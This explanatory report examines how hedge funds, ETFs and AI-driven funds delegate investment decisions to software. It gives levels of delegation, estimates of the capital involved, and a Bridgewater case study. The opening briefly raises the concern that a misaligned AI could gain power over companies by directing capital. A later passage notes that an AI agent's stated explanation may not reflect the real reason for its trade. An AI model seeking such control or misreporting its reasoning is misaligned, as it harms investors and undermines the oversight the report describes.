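# Handing investment decisions to algorithms: hedge funds, AI-managed products and control over capital

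## What it means to delegate an investment decision

An investment firm delegates a decision to software when a program settles something a person would otherwise have settled, such as which shares to buy, how much money to put into each, when to sell or how to vote. Delegation ranges from programs that rank companies for a manager, who then decides, to programs that trade all day without anyone looking at the individual orders. It affects the savers whose money is invested, and it underlies a concern in AI safety that a misaligned AI (a system that pursues goals its developers or users did not intend) could direct enough capital to gain power over companies. How justified that concern is depends on which decisions firms actually delegate.

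The money usually belongs to an asset owner, such as a pension fund or a sovereign wealth fund, which pays an asset manager to invest it. A manager's assets under management are the market value of what it invests for its clients. Much of this money sits in pooled funds. A hedge fund is a private fund that typically holds securities it can sell quickly. It often borrows money or sells short, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. Venture capital funds take minority stakes in start-ups. Private equity funds usually buy control of more mature companies, often with borrowed money, and take part in running them. These descriptions follow *Starting a Private Fund* (2024), a staff guide from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). An exchange-traded fund (ETF) is open to the public, and its own shares trade on a stock exchange. US ETFs generally have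 to register with the SEC, while hedge funds are often exempt, according to *Mutual Funds and ETFs* from FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator.

Venture capital reaches companies through the primary market, where they sell new securities to raise money. Hedge funds and ETFs trade mostly in the secondary market, where investors exchange existing securities.

### One fund, one trading day

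A hypothetical fund holds $100 million in shares of large companies. Its benchmark is an index of 100 companies, each with a weight of 1%, so a neutral holding in any one of them is $1 million.

Overnight, the fund's computers collect prices, company accounts and analysts' forecasts. People chose which data to buy and how to clean them, and a mistake at this stage carries through to every later calculation.

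A model uses the data to compute a signal for each company, a number that forecasts the return on its shares. *Systematic investing*, by Aberdeen Investments, describes a common method, which is to score every share on value (is it cheap?), quality (is the company sound and well run?) and momentum (has the price been rising?), then rank the shares. Managers combine several scores because each one fails at times. Value can lag for long periods and momentum can reverse sharply, according to the quantitative manager Robeco in *Innovation where it matters* (2026). Suppose one company's three scores average to a signal of +1.2, where the average company scores zero.

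The next choice is position size. This fund uses a simple formula:

weight = 1% + 0.5% × signal

The company's target weight is therefore 1.6%, or $1.6 million. The fund already holds $1 million of its shares, so it has to buy another $600,000. The 0.5% in the formula is a parameter, a stored value that sets how a model turns data into forecasts or trades. If someone changed it to 1%, the target would rise to 2.2% and the fund's bets on all the other companies would double as well, even though no forecast had changed and nobody had placed an order.

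A separate risk check then caps any holding at 2% of the fund, so the 2.2% position would stop at $2 million. Real funds add limits on exposure to each industry, borrowing and how far returns may differ from the index.

The fund then buys 12,000 shares at $50 each, for $600,000. A single order of that size might push up the price of a thinly traded stock, so institutions use execution algorithms, which split a large order into many small ones and send them to the market over time (SEC staff literature review, 2014). Here that might mean 60 orders of 200 shares during the trading day.

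The last decision comes months later, when the company holds its annual meeting. The fund now owns 32,000 shares, and a person or a program has to decide how to vote them on directors, executive pay and mergers.

### Execution is not allocation

A fund can automate how it splits orders into smaller trades and leave every other choice to people. If a manager decided on the $600,000 purchase herself, the execution algorithm controls only when the fund buys the shares and at what price. If the algorithm pays 0.5% too much, the fund loses $3,000. The decision to hold $1.6 million of the company can lead to a much larger loss, $320,000 if the shares fall by a fifth.

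British financial regulators record investment decisions separately from the execution of trades. Under Article 8 of the reporting standard in the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) handbook, an investment firm that trades for itself, or for a client who gave it discretion, must identify the person or algorithm that made the investment decision. Article 9 requires a different field to identify the person or algorithm that chose the trading venue or the conditions of execution. One report can therefore list a person in the first field and an algorithm in the second.

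The phrase "algorithmic trading" blurs this distinction. In EU law it covers any trade in which a computer determines even one feature of the order, such as its timing, price or quantity, but not trades in which the computer only routes the order to a venue. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), counts both programs that split up a human manager's order and programs that generate orders from their own signals. It excludes programs that only alert a trader to an opportunity, provided that the execution is not algorithmic either. ESMA adds that professional trading without algorithms is now the exception. A high figure for algorithmic trading is therefore weak evidence about how much capital software allocates.

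Execution algorithms can still do damage. After a flash crash in Nordic markets in 2022, ESMA and national regulators reviewed the checks that firms run on orders before sending them, and found that practices varied and were not always robust.

### Four levels of delegation

The scale below was created for this report and has no official standing. It applies to one decision at a time, so a fund can be at different levels for its signals, position sizes and votes.

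| Level | What the software does | What people do | In the $100 million fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Informs | Make the decision | The manager reads the ranking and picks shares herself |
| 2 | Proposes | Approve each decision | The program proposes the $600,000 purchase and the manager accepts or refuses |
| 3 | Decides within limits | Watch, and can stop it | The program buys under the 2% cap while risk staff monitor it |
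| 4 | Decides | Do not routinely review it | The program buys, and nobody regularly checks what it does |

Other scales divide the same range differently. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) has four steps, which for trading are retrieving market data, proposing trades, submitting approved orders, and executing and adapting alone. It separates a program that recommends trades from one that also submits the orders after approval, which matters for audit. It has a single step for everything beyond approval, whereas levels 3 and 4 of the scale used here differ in whether anybody is watching.

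Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels of autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They treat autonomy as a design decision separate from the system's capability. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) gives an example from institutional investing, in which a group of AI agents proposes and checks portfolios under the client's investment policy statement, the document that sets permitted assets and risk. The client can move the system towards close supervision by tightening the limit on deviation from the benchmark or setting minimum holdings for some asset classes, or give the same software much more freedom by relaxing those limits.

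According to *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), most real financial agents have bounded autonomy for now (levels 2 and 3), because firms restrict them with approval steps, position limits, audit trails and emergency stops.

An older vocabulary divides funds into systematic and discretionary. In a systematic fund, also called a quant fund, trades follow a model or written rules, while in a discretionary fund people decide each position. *Man vs. Machine* (Harvey, Rattray and colleagues, 2017) sorted more than 9,000 hedge funds this way and found the industry's own labels inadequate for the task. The word "quantitative" appeared only 1.7 times as often in descriptions of systematic macro funds as in those of discretionary ones, because nearly every fund does some quantitative analysis. The paper instead classed a fund as systematic if its description contained a word such as "algorithm",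 "model" or "computer". By that test, systematic funds made up 31% of hedge funds and held 26% of the assets at the end of 2014. The method relies on funds' own descriptions, so a discretionary fund that mentions a valuation model is misclassified as systematic.

A newer study by Shuang Chen, Clemens Sialm and David Xu, which the NBER summarises in *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026), also relies on self-description. The researchers used a language model to sort over 116,000 regulatory filings by investment advisers into categories, ranging from "AI-Autonomous", where AI directly drives the investment decisions, to filings that mention AI only as a risk. But these categories separate AI that drives trades from AI that helps with research, whereas the term "systematic" covers both.

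### Written rules, fitted models and AI agents

The software comes in three kinds. In the first, a person writes the rule, such as "sell any holding whose signal falls below −1", and chooses the threshold. Anyone who reads the rule can work out what the program will do.

With a fitted model, people choose the form and the data, and a computer finds the parameters. A simple version is

forecast return = a + b₁ × value + b₂ × quality + b₃ × momentum

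where the computer searches for the values of a, b₁, b₂ and b₃ that would have made the smallest squared errors on, say, twenty years of past returns. Four numbers are easy to inspect. A neural network may have millions, and its owners learn how it behaves mainly by testing it. The behaviour also shifts each time the firm refits the model to new data, without anybody writing a new rule. The hedge fund firm Bridgewater started a fund of nearly $2 billion in July 2024 with machine learning as the primary basis of its decisions, as Basak (2024) reported in *Bridgewater starts $2 billion fund that uses machine learning for decision-making*.

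An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through tools, such as placing trades, over many steps. It takes instructions in ordinary prose and works towards a trade by producing text. The Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds* describes a 19-year-old investor whose agent searches options data for large trades, scores them, checks the best against a list of criteria and buys. Unlike a fixed rule, an agent can handle a situation that its user never described. But it is less predictable, because the same instructions can lead to different trades each time it runs, and the explanation it writes may not give the real reason for its choice.

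Some systems combine these kinds. Man Group, a large listed hedge fund manager, has an AI agent called AlphaGPT that formulates rule-based signals, writes the code and tests it on historical data. People then approve the signals for live trading. Hedgeweek's *Man Group deploys agentic AI for quant signal discovery* reports that they had approved several dozen. The agent's research is at level 2, but once approved, the rules it wrote may trade at level 3. Calling the fund "rule-based" would be accurate but would omit that an AI agent wrote the rules.

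The kind of software does not determine the level of delegation. A written rule can run for years at level 4. Hedgeweek's *Magnetar to launch AI-powered hedge fund with bots replacing analyst teams* reports that Magnetar Capital plans a fund in which hundreds of AI bots do the work of research analysts while human portfolio managers keep the investment decisions. That fund would operate at level 2, although its software would be far more advanced than a written rule.

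### Four questions for any case

Firms' own descriptions often leave the level open. The founder of the hedge fund Abundance says that some of its strategies are already fully AI-driven, as Hedgeweek reported in *Instacart co-founder launches AI-driven hedge fund*. That could mean level 3 or level 4. Four questions help to settle such cases:

- Who reviews each decision, and do they do it before the trade or after?
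- Who can change the system, including its parameters, its data and its limits?
- Who can stop it?
- Who would notice if it went wrong?

European rules for algorithmic trading address the last three. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires a person designated by senior management to review any material change to a trading system before it goes live. ESMA treats retraining a machine-learning component as a change that should prompt firms to consider new tests, and warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a large untested change. It expects a firm that uses an outside provider's algorithm to be able to suspend the algorithm without the provider's consent. It also expects firms to have "hard blocks", order limits that a trader cannot override alone or evade by splitting an order.

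The rules in *General organisational requirements* call for risk and compliance staff with the skill to follow up automatic alerts and the authority to challenge traders. Such alerts are good at catching an order that is ten times too large but poor at catching a forecast that has stopped working. Suppose a fund expects to beat its index by 2% a year, and the yearly gap has a standard deviation of 4%. After T years, the average gap should be (2/4) × √T standard errors above zero, so it takes 16 years to reach the conventional threshold of two for statistical significance. A model could lose its edge, or someone could quietly tamper with it, long before returns alone gave proof.

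### Three hard cases

An index fund buys the shares in a published index in the index's proportions. Nobody reviews whether each purchase is a good idea, and ESMA counts automated rebalancing under preset rules as algorithmic trading, but the software makes almost no judgements. The index provider decides which companies belong (for the S&P 500, a committee does), and the manager cannot drop a company because it dislikes the shares. Staff can halt trading, and a fault would show quickly because anyone can compare the fund's return with the index's. The trading fits Level 3, with very little discretion inside the limits. The classification matters because index funds are so large that any total of delegated capital depends on whether they are included. It covers only the trading, since the fund still has to decide how to vote its shares.

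A stop-loss order is a standing instruction to sell if a price falls to a set point. Suppose the manager of the $100 million fund places one at $45 on her 32,000 shares. She reviewed the decision once, when she chose the figure, and she can cancel the order at any time. The program determines when the shares are sold, so this too is level 3, but for only one stock and one condition. She approved the price that triggers the sale, but the shares may sell at a different price. If bad news breaks overnight and the shares open at $38, an ordinary stop-loss sells at that price. The loss from $50 is then $384,000, when she may have expected $160,000.

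The manager who approves every AI proposal unread is formally at level 2. She can refuse any trade and might still catch an absurd one. But she supplies no judgement about the rest, and she has no reason to use her power to stop a system she does not look at. ESMA takes a similar view of orders that a trader must authorise: an algorithm still determined the order. The FCA's reporting rules do not settle the question. Article 9 requires the firm to determine whether a person or an algorithm was primarily responsible when both take part in execution, but Article 8 has a tie-break only for several people sharing an investment decision.

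The level should depend on what the manager does. If risk staff monitor the trades and can halt them, the arrangement is level 3; if nobody does, it is level 4. The number of proposals gives a first indication of how closely she can review them, since sixty approvals in ten minutes leave ten seconds for each. At Poesis, a new Californian firm, AI agents pick 80 to 100 large US companies and people approve the trades, according to The Insider's *Бывшие управляющие Capital Group и Goldman Sachs запускают хедж-фонд*. The firm expects to hold each share for about three years, which implies roughly 30 replacements a year, few enough for somebody to read every proposal. But reading a proposal does not guarantee an independent judgment. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a governance framework for AI agents, lists the risk that even systems that only advise can indirectly degrade the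 human's own decisions. A better test of real approval is how often the manager refuses and whether she can give reasons when she agrees.

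## How much capital is allocated with little human review

Nobody publishes how much money software invests at each level of delegation. Estimates have to rely on what regulators and data firms count, which is hedge fund assets, borrowing and the number of funds that advertise AI. Based on these counts, systematic investing accounts for at least about $0.6 trillion. The documented amount in public EU funds that rely mainly on AI is roughly a thousandth of that.

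### What the hedge fund total contains

*Hedge Fund Industry Asset Growth Shatters Records* (2026), from the data firm Hedge Fund Research (HFR), estimates that hedge funds managed $5.6 trillion in the middle of 2026, after a record rise of $409 billion in three months. Investment gains supplied $364 billion of that rise and new money only $45 billion, so the capital under a model's control can grow quickly without any investor choosing to delegate more. Hedgeweek's *Hedge fund assets edge to record $5.64tn* (2026) puts the total at $5.64 trillion at the end of September, after a third quarter with $34.5 billion of new money and $27.4 billion of losses.

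HFR sorts hedge funds by what they trade and why. It estimated that at mid-2026 equity hedge funds, which buy some shares and short others, held $1.76 trillion, and event-driven funds, which bet on mergers, bankruptcies and similar events, held $1.59 trillion. Relative value funds, which trade price gaps between related securities, held $1.43 trillion. Macro funds, which bet on broad movements in currencies, interest rates, commodities and share indices, held $857.5 billion, rising to $897.4 billion by September.

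The category closest to level 3 is Systematic Diversified, a type of macro fund in HFR's classification. Mathematical models run the investment process in these funds "with little or no influence of individuals over the portfolio positioning". Most of them follow trends, buying what has been rising and selling what has been falling, usually through futures (contracts to trade at a set price on a later date). The industry often calls them CTAs, after "commodity trading adviser", the American legal term for such managers.

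HFR's free releases give the growth in trend-following funds' assets but not the total. Those assets grew by $59 billion over the first nine months of 2026, a little over half of the $111 billion that all macro funds gained. If trend-followers also held that share of existing macro assets, they would have about $480 billion. That estimate is probably too high, because their returns were better than those of other macro funds during the period.

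HFR sells the full breakdown in its third-quarter report, whose contents list includes asset estimates for Systematic Diversified funds and for two groups of equity funds that rely on quantitative techniques. Even the full report would not be enough to calculate total systematic assets, because multi-strategy funds, with $900 billion, can combine model-driven and human-run portfolios. HFR's definition of an equity market neutral fund also includes sophisticated analysis of price data without specifying whether a person or a model makes the final decision.

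Official US statistics on private funds do not show whether a person or a model chose the holdings. Advisers with at least $150 million in private funds report to the SEC on a confidential form called Form PF. The SEC's *Private Fund Statistics* groups the results by type of fund, size and borrowing. The Federal Reserve's *Hedge Funds* (2026) draws on the same filings and splits holdings by instrument. Coverage may also shrink, because the SEC (2026) and the US futures regulator have proposed raising the filing threshold to $1 billion.

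### A floor and a ceiling

One public data series separates systematic from discretionary managers, but it covers only managed futures. BarclayHedge, a competitor of HFR, compiles it from figures the managers report. ION Analytics' *CTA Industry Assets Under Management* shows that the series counted $425.5 billion in managed futures at the end of March 2026, including $392.4 billion run by systematic traders and $15.6 billion run by discretionary traders.

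That $392 billion is a usable but uncertain lower bound. It is $58 billion higher than three months before, whereas HFR (2026) reports a gain of only $17.75 billion for trend-following funds in the same quarter. HFR's index of these funds returned 7.0%, which would explain about $23 billion of the increase from BarclayHedge's starting figure of $334 billion. New money could account for some of the remaining $35 billion, but HFR recorded net inflows of just $11.1 billion for all macro funds together. Managers who reported for the first time or revised their figures therefore probably explain much of the increase.

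The two firms also disagree about the size of the whole industry. ION Analytics' *Hedge Fund Industry Assets Under Management* gives $6.09 trillion for the end of March, while HFR gives roughly $5.2 trillion. BarclayHedge puts macro funds at $180 billion, less than a quarter of HFR's $821 billion. Even with its managed futures added, BarclayHedge's figure is more than $200 billion lower. Its "Algorithmic" category would be the most relevant here, but ION merges it with nine others, including mutual funds and funds with no category, into an "Other" line of $98.9 billion.

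Subtracting funds that typically invest on fundamentals from the mid-2026 total gives a ceiling on the capital allocated with little human review. HFR describes event-driven investing as typically based on fundamental rather than quantitative characteristics, and it places another $933 billion in Fundamental Value funds, which look for underpriced companies. Removing both groups leaves about $3.1 trillion. The ceiling is loose because people make the decisions in much of what remains, and a program that scores company accounts could belong to one of the groups removed.

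An estimate based on Harvey and colleagues' keyword test falls in between. The funds the test classified as systematic held 26% of hedge fund assets in 2014, and the same share of $5.64 trillion would be about $1.5 trillion. The 26% share is twelve years old and may not apply to every strategy.

All these figures also leave out systematic managers that are not hedge funds. Acadian Asset Management runs $233 billion by systematic methods and aims to beat equity indexes by a modest margin, according to Reuters' *Hedge funds are a top draw in Asia as investors look beyond bonds* (2026). That is more than half as much as all of BarclayHedge's systematic futures traders manage, and together they manage $625 billion. The overlap should be small because one group trades futures and the other mainly shares. The total for systematic investing is surely higher, since Acadian has several large competitors.

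### Borrowed money

A fund that borrows controls more than its clients' money, which is why the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimates hedge fund assets at roughly $13 trillion in early 2026, while HFR reports less than half as much. The IMF attributes the growth from $4 trillion in 2013 mainly to leverage, according to Reuters' *IMF says hedge funds' market footprint growing, merits closer scrutiny* (2026).

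Form PF shows the same gap. In the first quarter of 2025, hedge funds had $12.59 trillion in gross assets and $5.42 trillion in net assets, the part that belongs to investors. Borrowing equaled 52.3% of gross assets, or about $6.6 trillion. On average, funds held $2.32 of assets for every $1 of investors' money.

Multiplying the systematic floor by the average of 2.32 could mislead, because borrowing varies widely among hedge funds. Of the 2,076 large "qualifying" hedge funds in Form PF statistics, 722 borrowed nothing and together held about $1 trillion of net assets, while 40 borrowed at least nine times their net assets. The published tables don't show where systematic funds fall in that range. Trend-followers' market exposure can also exceed their assets even if they borrow nothing, because a futures contract gives exposure to a large position in return for a small deposit.

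Gross assets better indicate how far a model's forced sales could push down prices, while net assets show how much of their own money investors have entrusted to it. The table at the end of this section uses net assets.

### Funds that declare AI

Systematic funds may run on simple rules that people wrote decades ago. The most detailed count of funds that use AI is ESMA's *Artificial intelligence in EU investment funds* (2025). The researchers searched 825,000 prospectuses, key information documents and factsheets from 44,000 EU funds for "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" in 22 languages. They then read several thousand documents to separate funds that use AI to invest from funds that only own shares in AI companies.

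They found 145 funds, some of which had since closed. Just over half were equity funds, and 133 were open to retail investors. The number on the market doubled from 57 at the start of 2020 to 115 in mid-2023, then fell to 106 in the first quarter of 2024. Those 106 managed just over EUR 13 billion, about 0.1% of the assets in UCITS, the EU's standard type of public investment fund.

Most of these funds had delegated little. The researchers judged AI to be the main driver of investment decisions in only about 30% of them. They counted a fund that pursued growth "primarily" through an AI stock-scoring model, but not one whose manager used machine learning to help find promising shares. The AI-driven funds were small and held 5% of the money. Applied to the EUR 13 billion, that is about EUR 0.65 billion, or EUR 6 of every EUR 100,000 in UCITS. ESMA acknowledges that the classification is partly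 subjective, because fund documents do not always make clear how much human judgement remains. A fund classed as AI-driven could therefore be at level 2, 3 or 4.

The count is probably too low. The sample contains few alternative investment funds, the EU category that includes hedge funds, and Bridgewater's machine-learning fund alone opened with more than EUR 1.3 billion. Managers also have little reason to describe research tools in a prospectus. ESMA cites a survey by the consultancy Mercer in which 54% of asset managers worldwide said they used AI in their strategies or research, though only 14% saw it as a key part of the investment process. The count also stops in early 2024, before firms began giving AI agents money to invest on any scale. Only one fund in the sample mentioned generative AI.

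Equity funds that used AI did not clearly outperform other equity funds. Over the twelve quarters to mid-2024, they returned 1.11% a quarter on average, against 0.70% for the others. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.21 to +1.03 percentage points, which includes zero but also an advantage of about 4% a year. Relative to their benchmarks, the two groups performed almost identically, lagging by 0.37% and 0.35% a quarter respectively. Tests that controlled for size, age and other traits also found no significant difference, including for funds in which AI was the main decision-maker. There were few such funds, so the tests could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

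Funds that declared they used AI mostly had net outflows over the three years before the study, and their flows relative to fund size were almost always worse than those of other funds. So at least until 2024, public demand for AI-run funds was not moving much capital towards level 3.

### What firms report about autonomy

Surveys can identify uses of AI that never appear in a prospectus. ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) summarises 728 responses to a survey that ESMA and several national regulators ran in the third quarter of 2025, asking firms how they used AI. The firms listed 836 uses, about half of them in production and most of the others in development. They classed 5% of all uses, and 10% of those involving AI agents, as highly autonomous, with the "human out of the loop".

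About 42 of the 836 uses, or 5 per cent, were autonomous. The firms listed only 34 uses, autonomous or not, that directly involved investment decisions: 19 in portfolio optimisation, ten in algorithmic trading, three in high-frequency trading and two in robo-advice. ESMA did not publish how many of these 34 were autonomous, so the number could be anywhere from none to nearly all.

The survey is also a poor guide to sums of money, partly because it counts a translation tool and a trading model as one use each. A third of the respondents had ten or fewer staff. Portugal and Malta supplied 319 of the 728 answers, while Luxembourg, Europe's largest centre for investment funds, supplied five. ESMA does report evidence of similarly uneven adoption in Luxembourg and the Netherlands. Firms also described their own oversight, so a reported human in the loop may be approving proposals without reading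 them.

### Index funds, robo-advisers and double counting

Index funds are far larger than any of the groups above. They hold well over $10 trillion in the United States alone, though this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Because their level 3 trading involves so little discretion, the table lists them separately from money that follows a model's forecasts.

Robo-advisers, online services that use algorithms to build and rebalance savers' portfolios, manage some hundreds of billions of dollars. Totals vary widely, partly because some of the biggest providers combine algorithms with human advisers, and not all totals include those accounts.

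These totals overlap. When a saver puts $10,000 into a robo-adviser, the money usually goes into index ETFs, so both totals include it. BarclayHedge excludes funds of funds, which invest in other hedge funds, from its main total for this reason and lists their $345 billion separately. Form PF has a similar problem, because $2.1 trillion of hedge funds' gross assets falls into a category that includes cash and stakes in other funds. HFR counts trend-followers within macro, whereas BarclayHedge lists managed futures separately, so adding HFR's macro figure to BarclayHedge's managed futures figure would count many of the same managers twice.

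### Trading volume is not ownership

Claims that algorithms account for most trading on a market describe turnover, which depends on how often investors trade as well as how much they own. Suppose a high-frequency trading firm has $100 million of shares and buys and sells the whole position ten times a day. It trades $2 billion a day, or $500 billion over a year of 250 trading days. A pension fund has $50 billion of shares and replaces a tenth of them each year, selling $5 billion and buying $5 billion. The trading firm accounts for 98% of their combined trading but 0.2% of their combined shareholdings. It may own no shares overnight or on the day of a shareholder vote.

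If a pension fund uses an execution algorithm to split its orders, the algorithmic share of its trading volume rises to 100%, even though people chose every company in its portfolio.

### Estimates by level

The ranges below count net assets unless the row says otherwise. The rows overlap, so they do not add up to a total.

| Money | Level | Estimate | Date and source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
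| Hedge funds in which people decide, with software informing or proposing | 1 and 2 | $2.5–5.2 trillion | September 2026, Hedgeweek, minus the range for systematic hedge funds | A remainder; no source separates level 1 from level 2 |
| EU public funds that use AI as an aid | 1 and 2 | About EUR 12 billion | Early 2024, ESMA | Leaves out funds that use AI without declaring it |
| Systematic hedge funds and managed futures | Mostly 3 | $0.4–3.1 trillion; about $1.5 trillion if the 2014 share still holds | March 2026, ION Analytics (floor); mid-2026, HFR (ceiling); Harvey and colleagues (2014 share) | Managers report their own figures; the ceiling includes many funds run by people |
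| Systematic managers outside hedge funds | Mostly 3 | At least $0.23 trillion | October 2026, Reuters | A single firm |
| EU public funds driven mainly by AI | 2, 3 or 4 | About EUR 0.65 billion | Early 2024, ESMA | Covers few hedge funds; predates most AI agents |
| Index funds | 3, with almost no discretion | Over $10 trillion in the US | Order of magnitude, undated | The software carries out an index provider's choices |
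| Robo-advisers | Mostly 3 | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Order of magnitude, undated | Overlaps with index funds; some accounts involve human advisers |
| Money that nobody routinely reviews | 4 | No measured amount | Late 2025, ESMA: 5% of reported AI uses are highly autonomous | Counts uses, not money, and relies on firms' own descriptions |

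## Written decision rules at Bridgewater

Estimates of how much capital is managed systematically depend on managers describing their own methods accurately. Bridgewater Associates, which manages about $102 billion (Reuters, *Bridgewater's flagship macro fund posts double-digit gains this year, sources say*, 2026), is one of the few whose description has drawn a detailed public challenge. Ray Dalio founded the firm in 1975 and built it into the largest hedge fund firm. He attributed its success to written rules about how economies work, which computers applied. In *The Fund* (2023), the journalist Rob Copeland argued that a small group around Dalio chose the trades instead. Bridgewater has since opened a fund in which an AI system generates the rules.

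### From a belief to a position

Bridgewater's main fund, Pure Alpha, is a macro fund, so its rules concern whole economies. On *AIA Labs*, the web page of its AI research group, Bridgewater calls its traditional method an "expert system", in which people work out causes and effects and computers apply them. Dalio says, as Copeland retold it in a podcast interview, Rational Reminder's *Episode 292*, that he began writing down his conclusions about economic history in the 1980s and back-tested them, calculating how they would have performed on past data. Dalio calls the rules "timeless and universal", meaning they should work in different eras and countries. The firm keeps them secret, so the example below is invented.

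The starting belief is that bond prices rise when an economy grows more slowly than investors expected. The central bank tends to cut interest rates, and existing bonds become more valuable because they still pay the older, higher rate. To turn this into a rule, the researchers need something to measure:

surprise = reported growth − economists' average forecast

The rule is to buy a country's government bonds when the surprise is negative and sell them when it is positive, in proportion to the size of the surprise.

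Next the researchers test the rule on historical data, which must be the figures investors could see at the time. Suppose economists forecast growth of 2%, the government first reported 1%, and a year later it revised the figure to 2.5%. An investor at the time would have seen a shortfall and bought bonds, but a careless test using the revised figure would record a sale. Bridgewater says that its database covers every major economy and centuries of history and is "bitemporally" modelled. In such a database, each entry includes both the period it describes and the date it became known.

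Suppose the researchers run the rule on eight countries over four periods and it makes money in 24 of the 32 cases. A worthless rule should make money in about 16, and would reach 24 by luck about once in 290 tries. But all eight failures fall in the 1970s, when inflation was high and central banks raised rates despite weak growth. If the countries' bond markets move together that closely, the eight results from each period are closer to one test than to eight. With one test per period, the rule passed three out of four, and a worthless rule would do at least that well 31% of the time.

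The researchers could have the rule buy bonds only when inflation is below 4%. This condition makes economic sense and would give the rule a perfect record. But they would be choosing it after seeing the failures, and only one decade supports it.

According to one of the podcast's hosts, the historian Niall Ferguson has objected that Dalio's view of economic cycles cannot account for the events it would have wrongly predicted. Coding a rule partly addresses this objection, because people looking back tend to remember the slumps, while a program has to take a position in every month of the test, including the months when the expected slump never came.

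The last step combines the rule with others. Suppose that for US bonds the growth rule gives a score of +1.5, a rule about inflation gives −1 and a rule about government borrowing gives +0.5, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2:

0.5 × 1.5 + 0.3 × (−1) + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.55

If each full point corresponds to $200 million, the fund buys $110 million of bonds. Nobody has to judge that day whether bonds look attractive. But people chose the weights, and swapping those on growth and inflation would cut the combined score to 0.05 and the position to $10 million. The real system is much larger. Dalio has described an "investment engine" of hundreds of signals, according to Wainewright's review, *The Fund* (2023).

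### The management principles are a separate system

Dalio is better known for his "principles", which tell staff how to treat one another and settle disagreements, than for the investment rules that turn economic data into positions. A principle might tell an employee to criticise a colleague to his face. Copeland dates the principles to around 2005, when Bridgewater was already one of the five biggest hedge fund firms. They began as about ten pieces of advice and grew into the hundreds. Mathews (2023), in *Speaking at a Fortune event, Ray Dalio publicly addresses the bombshell book*, quotes a passage in which a newly hired executive objects that 375 principles are "an instruction manual".

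Bridgewater put both its investment rules and its management rules into software, so the two are easy to confuse. The Wall Street Journal reported that the firm was trying to automate most of its management, a story Dalio attacked as distorted, according to Institutional Investor. Such a project would affect how the firm handled its staff, but would not by itself show that software chose any trades.

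The best-known part of the management system is believability weighting, which is based on the principle that not all opinions are equally valuable. According to Copeland, employees rated one another from one to ten in many categories through an iPad app called the Dot Collector. The ratings fed into a profile called a "baseball card" and determined how believable each person was on a given subject. The votes of more believable people, and their ratings of others, carried more weight.

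Suppose five people vote on whether to promote a colleague. Three people, each with a weight of 1, vote no, and two people, with weights of 3 and 2, vote yes. The yes votes win by 5 points to 3, so the colleague is promoted even though most voters opposed it.

This can be a sensible way to vote. If people judge independently, weighting each vote by the logarithm of the odds that the voter is right gives the best chance of a correct result. If the three opponents are each right 60% of the time, weights of 3 and 2 suit colleagues who are right about 77% and 69% of the time. But this method requires records of who was right, and the Dot Collector gathered colleagues' opinions of one another, so a popular or powerful person could gain weight without being more accurate.

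Copeland alleges that Dalio rigged the system so that he was always the most believable person in the firm. The largest weight alone would not win him every vote. In the example, the person with a weight of 3 would lose 5 to 3 if everybody else disagreed. But if everyone else's believability also came from his ratings, as Copeland says it did, he could influence how much his opponents' votes counted before anybody voted.

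### Copeland's claim and the replies

Separately from his claim about the ratings, Copeland says that only about ten employees, called the "circle of trust", were allowed to propose a trade. He does not regard the process as quantitative or systematic, because they could call their own predictions rules. He also says that only a few hundred of about 2,000 employees worked on investing, and Mathews gives the book's figure as about 20%. Copeland credits the firm with an early lead in rules-based investing and excellent results until about 2005.

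Dalio and Bridgewater rejected Copeland's book when it came out. Bridgewater had threatened legal action before publication, according to Institutional Investor. In *Statement on a Recent Book about Ray Dalio and Bridgewater Associates*, Dalio said that Copeland had once applied for a job at the firm and been turned down, that he relied on dismissed employees and that the book contained invented dialogue. Dalio later told a Fortune conference that a fact checker had found more than 400 made-up points. Bridgewater called the overall narrative "ridiculous" and pointed to its long investment record and the clients and staff who had stayed for a decade or more.

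Neither statement addresses who chose the trades. In *CEO Nir Bar Dea's Statement to the Bridgewater Community*, Bar Dea (2023) told staff that much of the book was false but that answering it point by point would help to sell it. That is a plausible reason for not denying specific claims, and Bridgewater also has secret methods to protect, so the lack of a specific denial is only weak support for Copeland. His sources may well have had grudges, but he says he conducted hundreds of interviews, and it is easier to be right about how many people could propose a trade than about the wording of an old conversation.

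The investment results do not settle the question either. Pure Alpha returned less than 3% a year between 2012 and 2024, according to NDTV Profit's *Bridgewater, D.E. Shaw Among Top Hedge Fund Gainers Of 2025* (2026). Poor human judgement could explain this, but so could genuine rules that stopped working once competitors discovered them. Wainewright stresses that the book found no fraud, only a gap between the idea of a machine and the reality of a small team making the final decisions.

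Both accounts could also be partly true. Suppose a senior manager expects US bonds to fall and adds that view to the earlier example as a fourth rule, with a score of −2 and a weight of 0.3. The combined score falls from 0.55 to −0.05, and the fund sells $10 million of bonds instead of buying $110 million. Software still calculates the position and every trade still follows from a written rule, but one person's opinion has reversed the decision. A dated record of when staff wrote, tested and changed each rule would show how often this happened. It would support Dalio if the rules lasted for years, and Copeland if they appeared just before the trades they justified.

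Much of this dispute concerns the past, because Dalio gave up his role in investment decisions in 2020, when the firm set up an investment committee. He has since sold his remaining stake. It is not publicly known whether today's committee mostly approves rules or mostly picks trades.

### Rules that a model learns

The move from written rules to rules learned by machines began under Greg Jensen, now one of three co-chief investment officers. Reuters traces it to 2012, when he hired Dave Ferrucci from IBM's Watson project. The statistician Jasjeet Sekhon joined as chief scientist in 2018, and in 2023 the firm set up AIA Labs, named after its "artificial investment associate". According to Basak, the group tested its system from late 2023 on about $100 million of Pure Alpha's money. The fund of nearly $2 billion then opened in July 2024 with more than half a dozen clients.

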